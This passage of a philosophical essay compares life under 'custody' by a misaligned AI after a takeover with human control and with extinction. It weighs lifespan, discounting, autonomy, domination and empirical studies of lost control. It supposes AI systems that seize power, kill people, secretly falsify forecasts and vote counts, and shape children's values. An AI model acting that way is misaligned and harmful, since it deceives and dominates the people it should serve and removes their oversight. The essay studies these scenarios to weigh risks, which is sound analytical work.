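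That combination may count the same thing twice. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* notes that if people discount the future, their valuations of longer lives will show diminishing value. If a survey did not separate the two effects, its results would already include some of both, and a further discount would give later years too little weight. Power functions like Bostrom's are the usual choice, according to *QALYs without bias*, but surveys typically ask about durations within a normal lifespan. The health choices used to measure time preference, for example, covered 20 years. There is no evidence from experience on whether the thousandth year of life adds less than the thirtieth.

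Diminishing value also affects the custody ratio and the break-even quality differently. Bostrom applies the curve to a life's total quality-adjusted years. Between two certain outcomes, the life with the larger total still ranks higher, so custody with the medicine still matches human control without it at a quality of 3 percent. Applying the curve only to length, then multiplying by quality, raises the break-even quality to 7 percent. Adding the 3 percent discount raises the break-even quality to 56 percent under the first method and 65 percent under the second.

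A break-even quality of 3 percent is hard to accept in any case. It means that Mara should be indifferent between 40 typical years and 1,400 years that are each barely worth having. Gustafsson and Kosonen call a more general version of this result the Single Life-Path Repugnant Conclusion. They defend it with an argument in two steps, which can be put in terms of custody:

1. Start with 40 years at a quality of 1. Adding 1,360 years at a quality of 0.01 doesn't make Mara's life worse, since the added years are slightly good.
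2. Now spread the good things evenly, and raise the average a little, so that all 1,400 years have a quality of 0.04. The total rises from 53.6 to 56, which seems to be an improvement.

If both steps are right, 1,400 years at 0.04 are better for her than 40 years at 1. The second step is easier to reject, because it takes away everything that made the first 40 years worth looking forward to, such as falling in love or being good at her work, in exchange for making a thousand years or so slightly less dull. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild contentment makes up for losing the best things in life should not use the 3 percent figure. For them, the length of custody would not count for much unless it included at least some of those things.

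A related objection is that a very long life would become boring even if it started well. Gustafsson and Kosonen report that the philosopher Larry Temkin has listened to his favourite rock music, mostly from the late 1960s and early 1970s, so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure. They suggest that he try some new music. This reply is fair if people go on making new things, but it works less well if the AI holds culture fixed. People kept in the culture of the 2020s for a thousand years might stop enjoying their long lives.

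### Priority for people with less

So far, the curve has shown how much a year is worth to the person who lives it. A prioritarian adds that a benefit of a given size matters more morally when it goes to someone who is worse off. In Bostrom's example, a poor person usually gets more out of a hundred-dollar bill than a rich person does. But even if the rich person needed it just as much, perhaps for a taxi home, a prioritarian would rather the poor person had it.

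To apply this to lifespan, a prioritarian has to decide who is worse off. Of the several measures Bostrom considers, one treats people with fewer years left as worse off, which gives the old priority, and another treats people who have lived fewer years so far as worse off, which gives the young priority. He rejects the second measure with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 of a genetic disease, and a single dose of treatment would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims are equal or that the 20-year-old's is stronger. He finds a third measure more plausible, which compares the total length of people's lives and so counts the two as equally badly off.

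The third measure counts each doubling of a person's total lifespan equally, which is a strong form of priority. It makes custody without the medicine look considerably better than it does when every year counts equally. Mara's total lifespan is 33 years if she dies in an extinction, 73 in ordinary custody, and 1,433 under human control with the medicine. Her custody ratio is ln(73/33) / ln(1,433/33), or 21 percent, up from 3 percent. The ratio is 44 percent for an eight-year-old with 70 years left and 3 percent for an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left. On this measure, children get much of what matters from an ordinary life in custody, even though they lose more than a thousand years.

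Bostrom also says that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but it still exists. If an AI provided the same treatment everywhere, people who now expect the shortest lives would gain the most, and a prioritarian would give those gains more weight. Custody with the medicine would then compare even better with a human world that left the present gaps in place.

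### The "full cup"

On a more radical view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. Bostrom compares this to a cup that holds only so much life. He distinguishes this view from the "fair innings" view in bioethics, which concerns whether someone gets their fair share of years. If everyone began living to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, but on the cup view, living far beyond seventy would still add little.

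If years after seventy are worth nothing, Mara has 37 years left to gain. She gets all of them by living to 73 in ordinary custody and would gain no more by living for 1,400 years, so the ratio is 1. For a whole population the ratio would be slightly lower, because some people in ordinary custody would die before seventy, but on this view people would still lose almost nothing if the AI withheld its medicine.

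Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the conditions that usually come with it. People over seventy often face illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of friends, so more years under those conditions may understandably have limited appeal. If medicine restored them to full health, and their friends and family were still alive, it is hard to see why life should stop being good for them at a particular age.

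He adds that even under present conditions, old people often want more time. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would give up at most a month. People who made decisions for the patients underestimated this reluctance. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

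A defender of the full cup could reply that these answers concern only the last year or so of life. Wanting to keep eleven months out of twelve does not show that someone would gain much from another thousand years. The defender might also base the view on what people do with their lives rather than on their health. By seventy, many people have raised their children and finished the work they cared about most, and a healthy body would not give them those things to do again. But it would let them do other things, and some people already start second families or careers in middle age.

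Several of Bostrom's readers point out that most people show little interest in living for centuries and many are repelled by the idea. This is some evidence for the full cup, though people who have only seen frail old age may be imagining more of it. Their reluctance also matters less if treatment is voluntary, since anyone could stop when they wanted to.

The strongest reason for doubt is that later years can dominate the total even if each one counts for little. If each year after seventy were worth a tenth of an earlier one, Mara would get the equivalent of 173 years from the long life and 37 from the ordinary one, so the ordinary life would be worth 22 percent as much. Even if each later year were worth a hundredth, the figure would be 73 percent. To treat the medicine as unimportant, someone has to believe that healthy years after seventy are worth almost nothing, which is a much stronger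 claim than that they are worth less than earlier ones.

### The results together

The table summarizes these results. The ratio is always 1 when people live equally long under custody and human control. Where two break-even figures appear, the first applies diminishing value to quality-adjusted years and the second applies it to length alone.

| How to weigh the years | Same lifespan under both | Custody 40 years, human control 1,400 | Custody 1,400 years, human control 40 | Break-even quality in the last case |
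|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 1 | 3% | 35 | 3% |
| 3% discount | 1 | 56% | 1.8 | 56% |
| 3% discount, world population by age | 1 | about 70% | 1.4 | about 70% |
| Diminishing value | 1 | 7% | 14 | 3% or 7% |
| 3% discount and diminishing value | 1 | 65% | 1.5 | 56% or 65% |
| Priority for shorter lives (Mara) | 1 | 21% | 4.7 | 3% |
| Full cup (Mara) | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 100% |

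These figures assume that everyone survives the takeover. If about 65 percent of people survive in cases where humanity does, as Greenblatt guesses, custody is worth about 65 percent as much in every row that adds up people's years. If all years count equally, the break-even quality rises only from 3 to 4 percent. With a 3 percent discount and the world's actual ages, custody with the medicine is worth 0.65 × 32.6, or about 21 years per person, compared with 23 under human control without advanced AI. At this discount rate, longer lives fall slightly short of making up for the deaths in the takeover, even if years under custody are just as good.

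Moderate discounting changes the result more than any other adjustment here except the full cup. At a 3 percent discount rate, people denied the medicine lose less than half of what human control would give them. With no discounting, they lose nearly all of it, even if added years have diminishing value. The case for discounting a person's own life is weak unless that person's psychology really fades, so the low ratios deserve more weight than the high ones. Access to the medicine is then one of the main things that determine how good custody is for people already alive.

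### Living long enough to use the stars

In 2003, Bostrom argued that some people alive today could survive long enough to benefit from resources across the universe. They might use these to expand their minds or run them much faster, and so experience perhaps billions of years. He thought it unwise to put the chance of this below about 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts have failed.

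If every year counts the same, a small chance of an extremely long life outweighs everything else. A 1 percent chance of living a billion years is worth 10 million years. If only human control offered that chance, custody with 1,400-year lives would be worth about 0.014 percent as much as human control. If the AI offered a one-in-ten-thousand chance of living a billion years, that figure would rise to about 1 percent. The comparison then depends almost entirely on the small probabilities of such a long life under human control and under custody, which nobody knows how to estimate.

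The kind of diminishing value used above doesn't solve this, because with a curvature of 0.26 the ratio for 1,400-year custody is still only about half a percent. By contrast, the exponential curve that Bostrom's 2026 paper uses as a check levels off. At his rate and without discounting, 40 years are worth 37, 1,400 years are worth 249, and no life is worth more than 250, so the 1 percent chance of a billion years adds almost nothing. A 3 percent discount has a similar effect, making that chance worth less than three extra days.

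Under custody, the AI by definition controls these resources, but it could give people some of them. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If an AI gave people a billionth of them, eight billion people would share 10,000 stars. By his figures for computing power, those stars could power simulations of about 10 billion billion human brains per person.

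If welfare kept rising in proportion to resources, custody that left people 10,000 stars out of 10 trillion would be worth only a billionth as much as having them all. But if one person's welfare stopped rising long before it took billions of billions of brains to support, people alive today would do about as well with 10,000 stars as with 10 trillion. Bostrom leaves open which is right. He notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but he thinks new technology could provide much better uses for wealth.

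## Whether losing control is a loss to the person who survives

The 0.9 quality weight for Mara's years in custody was only an illustration. One reason to set it below 1 is that people in custody no longer decide what happens to humanity. Whether that makes Mara's own life worse depends on which kind of control she loses and on what makes a life good for the person living it.

### Control over a life and control over the future

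Individual control is a person's control over her own day, work, home and relationships. Collective control is humanity's power over its future. In custody, Mara has lost collective control but kept most of her individual control.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a similar distinction. He defines incapacitation as people losing the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, and disenfranchisement as humanity losing its influence over civilisation. An AI could cause one without the other. For example, to stop people from threatening it, it might only need to deny them a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Other writers use "disempowerment" much more broadly. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example of disempowerment.

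People can also lose control over their own lives while humans still run the world. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of conversations with AI assistants, found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and users appeared to follow them word for word. Someone who lets an assistant write the message that ends her marriage, for example, has given up some of that control.

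One person's share of collective control is tiny. If the other 8.3 billion people vote in a world referendum by tossing fair coins, the chance of an exact tie, which Mara's vote would break, is about √(2/(π*N*)), where *N* is the number of other voters. That is 1 in 114,000, so if the outcome matters as much to her as a year of her life, her vote is worth about five minutes to her. If each of the others is even slightly more likely to choose one side, by 50.1% to 49.9%, her vote is worth practically nothing.

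Ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, as Wiblin writes in introducing an interview with the AI researcher David Duvenaud. Nearly a third of the people alive today are under 20, and most of them have never voted in a national election. It would be odd to conclude that their lives are much worse for it.

But this argument covers only Mara's own power to change what happens, and she also benefits from power that other people hold. A patient with no say in how a hospital is run still has a lot at stake in whether doctors run it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals, with no single central authority. Mara could have almost no influence over that capacity and still depend on it for nearly everything she values.

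### How collective power protects individual freedom

Mara's freedom to choose her work and friends is safer if whoever might take it away would lose something by doing so. Governments today need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and keep the economy going. An AI with effectively all power needs none of this, so it could let Mara run her own life for years and then take that freedom away.

Astral Codex Ten asks why Native Americans still have some land and rights after losing to European settlers. One reason is moral, as enough Europeans came to oppose wiping them out. Native Americans could also do enough damage in a last fight that their remaining resources weren't worth taking, and other minorities have reason to defend Native Americans' rights because their own could be next. A misaligned AI might have no conscience about humans, and the damage humans could do would shrink as AIs grew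 stronger. Whether humans found allies would depend on how divided the AIs were. If all copies of a model shared values, they would have little need for laws that protect minorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenarios, gave only about a 5 percent chance that humans would keep a similar place under shared laws.

Bales's more hopeful reason is that a very powerful AI might have little interest in controlling people, because it would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their anger. The danger of control would be greatest while an AI was strong enough to rule people but weak enough to need or fear them. It would also be greater if the AI had goals on a vast scale and pursued them as far as it could, because it might then treat even minor interference as a threat. People could also lose their freedom without the AI wanting to control them, if it took the land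 and other resources they depend on.

To estimate the value of collective control as protection, suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the AI permanently takes away people's individual freedom. Over the next 40 years, Mara could expect about 33 free years. With the life-extending medicine, she could expect only about 93 free years out of 1,400, or 7 percent.

Human governments also take away people's freedom, but people can sometimes win it back. Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, leaves them no realistic way to do so. If tyranny were just as likely to begin under human control, but lasted 25 years on average, people would be free for about 80 percent of a very long life. In this example, collective control is better only because it makes the loss of freedom temporary.

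The argument from Mara's tiny share therefore fails if she will live for many centuries, unless the AI is extremely reliable. It is stronger if she will live for 40 years and the AI is fairly stable. In both cases, she loses because her individual freedom is less secure, and a year without that freedom could still be worth living.

### What accounts of welfare imply

Losing collective control might also be bad for Mara even if the AI never took advantage of it. Suppose an AI takes over without anyone noticing. Parliaments still pass laws, but the AI falsifies their forecasts and the vote counts so that every important decision goes its way. Mara's life goes exactly as it would have under human control, and she dies without finding out.

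According to hedonism, how well a person's life goes for them is its balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist would therefore say that Mara has lost nothing. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years trying to find out how a child disappeared, and dies wrongly believing she has solved the case. Hedonists hold that her failure did not in itself make her life worse for her.

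If Mara knew about the takeover, a hedonist would count any anger, boredom or worry it caused her. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) gives some reason to expect such effects. It reports that people who leave work by choice may fare much better than those forced out, even in the same material circumstances. A hedonist would also count any relief. For example, someone who used to lie awake worrying about nuclear war might sleep better.

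On desire-based accounts, Mara loses something if she wants humans to govern themselves, even if she never learns that they don't.

Objective-list accounts hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Hooker's list has five items: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He tests each one by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that item. The more autonomous life seems better to him. He argues that two lives can differ in autonomy and be equal in everything else, because autonomy can bring pleasure and achievement but also leads to missed pleasures, ruined friendships and failed projects. This is his answer to the objection that the more autonomous life seems better only because it contains more pleasure or achievement.

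If autonomy is on the list, losing it makes a life worse even if the person doesn't notice. But autonomy as Hooker describes it is mostly individual. He says a person has it to the extent that she has a variety of important options and that her choices reflect values she has thought about at least once. In the hidden takeover, Mara still decides by her own values whom to marry and what work to do. Her vote was hardly an important option in the way a career is, because it almost never changed the result.

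An AI would take away more autonomy if it closed off major choices, such as moving to another planet, or shaped what people wanted. Hooker says that if Jack controlled Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, she would lack autonomy. An AI that raised children to be content with its rule would do something similar, and the children and anyone watching them might see no sign of a loss.

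People would lose other goods on the list too. In the hidden takeover, Mara lacks important knowledge because she is badly wrong about who runs her world. A campaigner who spends thirty years getting a law passed has achieved much less than he thinks if the AI had already decided to allow it. Open custody would spare people these illusions but might cause them more distress. A hedonist could therefore prefer hidden custody for Mara's sake, while someone who accepts Hooker's list could prefer open custody.

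None of this shows how large the loss is, and Hooker gives no weights for the five items. If they counted equally and custody halved Mara's autonomy, her years would be worth 10 percent less. If it took away all her autonomy, they would be worth 20 percent less. Someone who thinks autonomy matters more than everything else on the list would get a much larger loss. But to conclude that her life had no value, that person would have to say that her friendships and pleasures are worth nothing without autonomy.

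### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Someone who plugged in would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, even for a life that felt better than their own, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) calls this perhaps the most prominent objection to hedonism.

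This supports the idea that the hidden takeover could be bad for Mara even though it changes none of her experiences. But it doesn't show that the loss of collective control is what would make it bad. The machine also takes away real friends, real achievements and nearly all true beliefs about the world. Under custody, Mara keeps her friends, and if the custody is open, she also knows the truth about it. A person could refuse the machine to keep real friends, achievements and true beliefs without caring who governs.

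People might also refuse because they don't trust the machine or are attached to the life they have. One way to check is to reverse the choice. If Mara were told that she had been in the machine since birth, and that her real life was outside with people she had never met, she might well choose to stay. If so, her refusal to plug in was partly a refusal to leave the people she knows. A hedonist can also say that people care about some things that aren't good for them, as a parent might give up her own happiness for her child's.

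Nozick asks whether we would give up an ordinary life for the experience machine, which is closer to a choice between human control and custody. To compare custody with extinction, we should make death the alternative to plugging in. Someone who would refuse the machine today might accept it if they were going to die tonight. Anyone who would accept it in that case thinks a life without real friends, achievements or control can still be better than no further life, and custody need not take away nearly as much.

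### A cut in every year or one fixed loss

There are two simple ways to count the loss of control. One is to cut the quality of every year by a share *c*, so that *T* years are worth *T* × (1 − *c*), which suits the view that autonomy is part of what makes each year good. The other is to subtract a fixed *L* typical years per person, leaving *T* − *L*, which suits a loss that happens once, such as the collapse of a politician's life's work.

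The table applies both models to lives of 40 and 1,400 years, on the assumptions that a year would have a quality of 1 without the loss and that extinction is worth zero.

| Loss of control | Value of 40 years | Value of 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 40 | 1,400 |
| 10% cut in every year | 36 | 1,260 |
| 50% cut in every year | 20 | 700 |
| 110% cut in every year | −4 | −140 |
| Fixed loss of 4 years | 36 | 1,396 |
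| Fixed loss of 20 years | 20 | 1,380 |
| Fixed loss of 40 years | 0 | 1,360 |

For a 40-year life, a 10 percent cut equals a fixed loss of 4 years. For a 1,400-year life, the cut removes 140 years and the fixed loss still removes only 4. If people would live equally long under human control, the cut gives a custody ratio of 0.9 at both lengths, while the fixed loss gives 0.9 for the shorter life and 0.997 for the longer one. Discounting narrows this difference, because a fixed loss comes at the start. At a 3 percent rate, 1,400 years are worth only 32.6, and losing 4 of them is a loss of 12 percent.

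Even a 10 percent cut in the value of life under custody would be a huge loss. People alive today have 372 billion years left, so the cut would equal losing 37 billion typical years, about as many life-years as early deaths now take in two decades. But custody would still preserve the equivalent of the other 335 billion if everyone survived the takeover.

However long the life lasts, a cut can erase the gap between custody and extinction only if *c* is at least 100 percent, which means the years are no longer worth living. At a 99 percent cut, 40 years are still worth 0.4 of a typical year, and 1,400 years are worth 14 typical years. Someone might reasonably doubt that such a life is worth much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul in heaven who can choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, with its faint pleasures,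 for as long as it likes. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, but that preference doesn't imply that the oyster would be better off dead.

If the fixed loss *L* is that humanity no longer governs itself, a person suffers it in an extinction too, so it should be subtracted from both outcomes. Custody is then worth *T* − *L* and extinction is worth −*L*, so the difference between them is *T*, the same as if there were no loss. Subtracting the loss only from custody gives a result that is hard to believe. If the loss were 10 years, an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left would be better off dead, even if she would enjoy every remaining day.

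Only a loss that survivors alone suffer, such as grief or humiliation, can narrow the gap. But people suffer grief and humiliation during the years they live, so these already count toward the quality of those years. If Mara's grief outweighed everything good in the next 40 years, her life in custody would not be worth living, and the fixed loss would equal a cut of more than 100 percent in the value of those years. The fixed loss makes sense mainly for comparing custody with human control.

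### What would make custody worse than death

Custody is worse for someone than extinction only if the bad in the rest of her life outweighs the good. The usual example in philosophy is a person in terrible agony that will not end. Less extreme suffering could be enough if it took up much of the day. If an hour of severe pain is three times as bad as an ordinary waking hour is good, pain would have to fill a quarter of Mara's waking life, about four hours a day, to cancel out the good.

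Losing a vote, or even all hope of ever having one, is nowhere near this. Custody would have to involve something like untreated pain, long isolation, constant terror or exhausting forced labour. It would also have to prevent people from ending their lives.

An AI could create such conditions without any ill will. Astral Codex Ten describes two hypothetical AIs. One wants people to feel pleasure and keeps them on opioids. The other wants their lives to have meaning and keeps giving them challenges. The people on opioids might do well by a hedonist's standard and terribly by Hooker's. The second AI could make people miserable by any standard if it cared how hard their challenges were but not how they felt.

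Deliberate cruelty may be less likely. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that sadism and revenge are more likely in a human who seizes power than in an AI, partly because developers would try not to train an AI to have such motives. It also acknowledges massive uncertainty about what future AIs will value. The argument seems a good reason to think that most forms of custody would not be torture, but it is too weak to rule torture out, so the average quality weight should include the chance of it. For instance, with a 5 percent chance that each year in custody has a quality of −3 and a 95 percent chance that each year has a quality of 0.9, the average is about 0.7.

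### Why a kind master still dominates

So far, losing control has mattered only if it makes someone's life worse. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different objection, from the republican tradition in political theory. In his view, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will and with impunity, even if that power is never used. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) recounts Pettit's example of a horse whose rider gives it free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider lets it, so Pettit says it is not free.

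Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He compares people under a benevolent AI to the pets of kind owners, who may roam the house freely but still depend on their owners' goodwill. Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want and listen carefully. He argues that a government is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds that Pettit requires citizens to share equally in control over those in power, which is hard to achieve when the ruler is far more capable than they are.

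Sparrow also expects people to flatter an AI that might turn against them, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. Both affect people's welfare, so they belong in the quality weight. Domination itself would remain even if nobody worried. But someone who has already lowered the quality weight because people depend on the AI's goodwill should not count that dependence again as a separate complaint.

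Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would give us an equally good reason to hope that God does not exist, since no one could overthrow God either, however good God was. Luck then describes a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity and people decide to attack alien civilisations before they can become a threat. A superintelligence with the power to stop people from attacking dominates them, but the future in which it stops them is better than the one in which it can't. He concludes that domination may be acceptable if the dominator leaves people as much freedom as it can and interferes only for the right reasons.

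Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would meet this standard, and an AI that had killed billions while taking power would be especially unlikely to meet it. Sparrow's charge therefore seems correct for most forms of custody. Bales likewise thinks that power over people can be domination even when it benefits them, if benefiting them is not its purpose. But he treats domination as a harm to weigh against those benefits, which here include being alive.

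An AI that drives humanity extinct also dominates people, and it uses its power over them to kill them. So if what matters is having choices that no one can take away at will, extinction gives people no more of them than custody does. Mara still has some choices in custody, although the AI can take them away, and she has none if she is dead.

A republican could rank extinction above custody only by treating domination as an evil worth ending even if everyone who suffers it dies. Domination could last for centuries under custody but would end within weeks if humanity went extinct. Some people have said they would rather die than live under a master, and they may mean it about their own lives. But applied to everyone, that judgement would imply that a slave owner could improve matters by painlessly killing a slave who was glad to be alive.

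It would also have strange implications for children. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would also remove the care and intimacy children need. Laws and relatives limit what parents can do, so a child's position is better than Mara's. But if domination were bad enough to outweigh life, even a limited amount should make childhood look like a serious misfortune, and it doesn't. Sparrow himself concedes that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and a choice between that and everyone's death seems to be one of them.

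### Complaints of death and trauma

Contractualism is the view, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists look at the complaint that each individual could make. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because these are complaints that actual people could make.

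The same test applies to custody. People who die in the takeover have a complaint about their deaths. Survivors don't, but they can have a complaint about trauma, and they have more time to suffer it than the victims of a quick extinction, who die within weeks. Mara might grieve for friends who were killed, or feel for years that nothing humans do matters any more. Either would give her a real complaint against whoever caused the takeover.

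Complaints about losing control are unlikely to outweigh a complaint about death. If custody is worth 36 typical years to Mara after subtracting her grief, killing her to spare her that grief would deprive her of those 36 years, so she could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. She could also reasonably reject a principle that allowed the AI to take over when humans could have stayed in control. Similarly, a kidnapper who feeds his victim well still wrongs him, even if the victim would rather be held captive than die.

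Contractualism gives a less comfortable answer when people fare very differently in custody. Many contractualists compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Suppose one man suffers through 40 years of custody at a quality of −1, while everyone else has a life like Mara's. His complaint against custody amounts to 40 years, and each other person's complaint against extinction amounts to about 36. If the largest single complaint always wins, eight billion people should die to spare one man. Most of the problem would go away if the AI let him end his own life.

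A contractualist could also judge the choice before anyone knows who the unlucky man will be. Each person then has a one in eight billion chance of living his life and is almost certain to have a life like Mara's, so nobody has a strong complaint against custody. This seems the better approach if the suffering would fall at random. If everyone knew in advance who would suffer, for example because the AI had singled out people who once tried to shut it down, those people could object that other people's good prospects were no comfort to them.

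Some objections to losing control do not depend on harm to any individual. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, report that the philosopher Johann Frick places the wrongness of extinction outside its effects on individual people. Someone could likewise regard the end of human self-government as terrible even if it harmed no one, but extinction would end human self-government too.

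## What studies of people who lost control suggest

Humanity has never lost control of its future, so nobody has measured how much worse life would get if it did. Researchers have studied smaller losses of control, in nursing homes, at work and in jail, and have asked people how much money would make up for giving up elections. These studies give a rough idea of how much custody might lower the quality of each year of life, a figure that has so far been a guess.

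### Nursing homes

A good nursing home resembles comfortable custody in that the staff provide food, warmth and medicine, and the residents have little say in how the place runs. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. They tested this in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, where the administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. Residents on the fourth floor heard that they were responsible for themselves, and they got some choices to make and a plant to look after. Residents on the second floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and they got plants that the staff looked after.

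Residents on the fourth floor became more alert, more active and happier than those on the second. Eighteen months later, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as doing better. Seven of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the second.

Halving the death rate would be a surprisingly large effect for a short speech and a houseplant, and the evidence for it is weak. Even if the treatment did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 percent of the time. That calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the 91 residents as if each had been assigned to a group separately. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, the researchers picked two floors with similar residents and then chose at random which floor would hear which message. The study therefore compared only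 two floors, and a kinder night nurse or an outbreak of flu on one of them could have made the same difference. The evidence on happiness is even weaker, because only 45 residents took part in that measurement.

Later experiments were no bigger. Banziger and Roush studied 40 residents of an Ohio home, some of whom took charge of a bird feeder outside their window, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compares two groups of 14.

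A follow-up by Schulz and Hanusa (1978) is more worrying for people who already have control and would lose it. Schulz had divided 40 retirement home residents into four groups. One group chose when students visited and for how long, a second only knew in advance when they would come, a third got visits at random times, and a fourth got none. While the visits lasted, the first two groups did better than the others. After the visits stopped, those two groups declined and ended up worse off. Losing company can't be the whole explanation, since the third group lost its visitors too. But each group had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have changed the result.

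The staff stayed in charge in all these homes. The administrator in Hamden could have taken back the choices and the plants the next morning. The experiments therefore tested what happens when people gain some individual control while the same authority still runs everything. If the results are right, an AI could prevent some of the harm of custody by leaving people real everyday decisions, and could do harm by granting such decisions and later taking them away.

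It might not matter whether the control is real. Perlmuter and Monty reviewed experiments with humans and animals and report that the mere illusion of control improves performance in many situations. This suggests that people might not suffer these psychological effects in a hidden takeover, where they wrongly believe humans still govern.

### Control at work

The Whitehall II study, which followed 10,308 British civil servants, found more heart disease among those with little control over their work. *Psychosocial job conditions and biomarkers of cardiovascular disease* cites a later, much larger analysis of 46 studies that followed workers over time. Those in high-strain jobs, which combine heavy demands with little control, developed coronary heart disease at a 34 percent higher rate.

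It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the lack of control. *Job Strain, Job Insecurity, and Incident Cardiovascular Disease* followed 22,086 American women for ten years. Those in high-strain jobs had 38 percent more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than women whose jobs had low demands and high control. But women with high demands and high control also had 38 percent more, so in this group the demands seem to have caused the harm. Low control also doesn't seem to harm every part of the body. *Job strain and effort–reward imbalance as risk factors for type 2 diabetes* found no clear link between job control and diabetes among the Whitehall civil servants.

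People with little control at work also tend to have lower pay and worse housing, and researchers can't fully adjust for these differences. Nobody has randomly assigned people to careers with more or less control.

Even if low control causes heart disease, this has only a limited effect on the quality weight. The sum counts years lost to early death separately, and an AI with good medicine could prevent many of those deaths. Custody might also place few demands on people. Someone with no boss, deadlines or rent is not in the position of a worker in a high-strain job, even if she has little say in how the world is run.

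### Freedom and how people rate their lives

Surveys of whole countries come closer to measuring the quality of a year. The Gallup World Poll asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. It also asks whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, from the 2026 *World Happiness Report*, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) use 2,365 annual averages from 155 countries to estimate how the two answers are related. They hold constant income, healthy life expectancy, generosity, corruption and whether people have someone to count on.

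They estimate a rise of 1.546 points on the ladder when the share of people satisfied with their freedom goes from zero to 100 percent. If 80 percent are satisfied today and custody lowered this to 20 percent, the predicted fall would be 0.6 × 1.546, or 0.93 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.3.

When Helliwell and colleagues also hold people's positive and negative emotions constant, the estimate drops to 0.734 and the predicted fall shrinks to 0.44 points. They infer that much of freedom's effect comes from making people's days more enjoyable. If so, the larger estimate is the right one for custody, because that lost enjoyment is part of the harm.

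The larger estimate could still be too high, because cheerful people may be more satisfied with everything, including their freedom. To check this, Helliwell and colleagues split each country's respondents into two random halves and used one half's answers about freedom and other social conditions to predict the other half's ladder scores. The estimates fell by less than 6 percent, so individual moods are an unlikely explanation. But the test doesn't rule out a mood shared across a country, and the researchers warn that happier people may come to feel freer.

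The question about freedom concerns individual control, and the country rankings are only weak evidence about collective control. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States have almost identical scores, all about 6.82, although people in the two monarchies cannot vote out their rulers. This shows that people can rate their lives highly without choosing who governs them, but the three countries differ in too many other ways to show that elections add nothing to people's lives.

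### What people would pay to stay free

Another way to value freedom is to look at what people give up to keep it. In *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom*, Abrams and Rohlfs (2011) used data from a randomised bail experiment in Philadelphia. They estimate that the typical felony defendant in their sample would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or about $11 a day.

This seems very little to pay to stay out of jail, and poverty is probably a large part of the reason. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2018) reports that defendants in a different sample had earned less than $7,000 on average before their arrest, and that only half posted bail even when it was $5,000 or less. An article in Inquest, a criminal-justice magazine, points out that a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. Instead of willingness to pay, it uses people's choices between spending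 time in jail and being the victim of a crime.

The price is hard to convert into a quality weight. If avoiding 90 days in jail is worth $1,000, a year of freedom is worth about $4,100. That is 58 percent of a $7,000 annual income, but only 4 percent of the value of a healthy year of life if such a year is worth $100,000. The price also covers much more than liberty, since people in jail lose wages and time with their children and may face violence.

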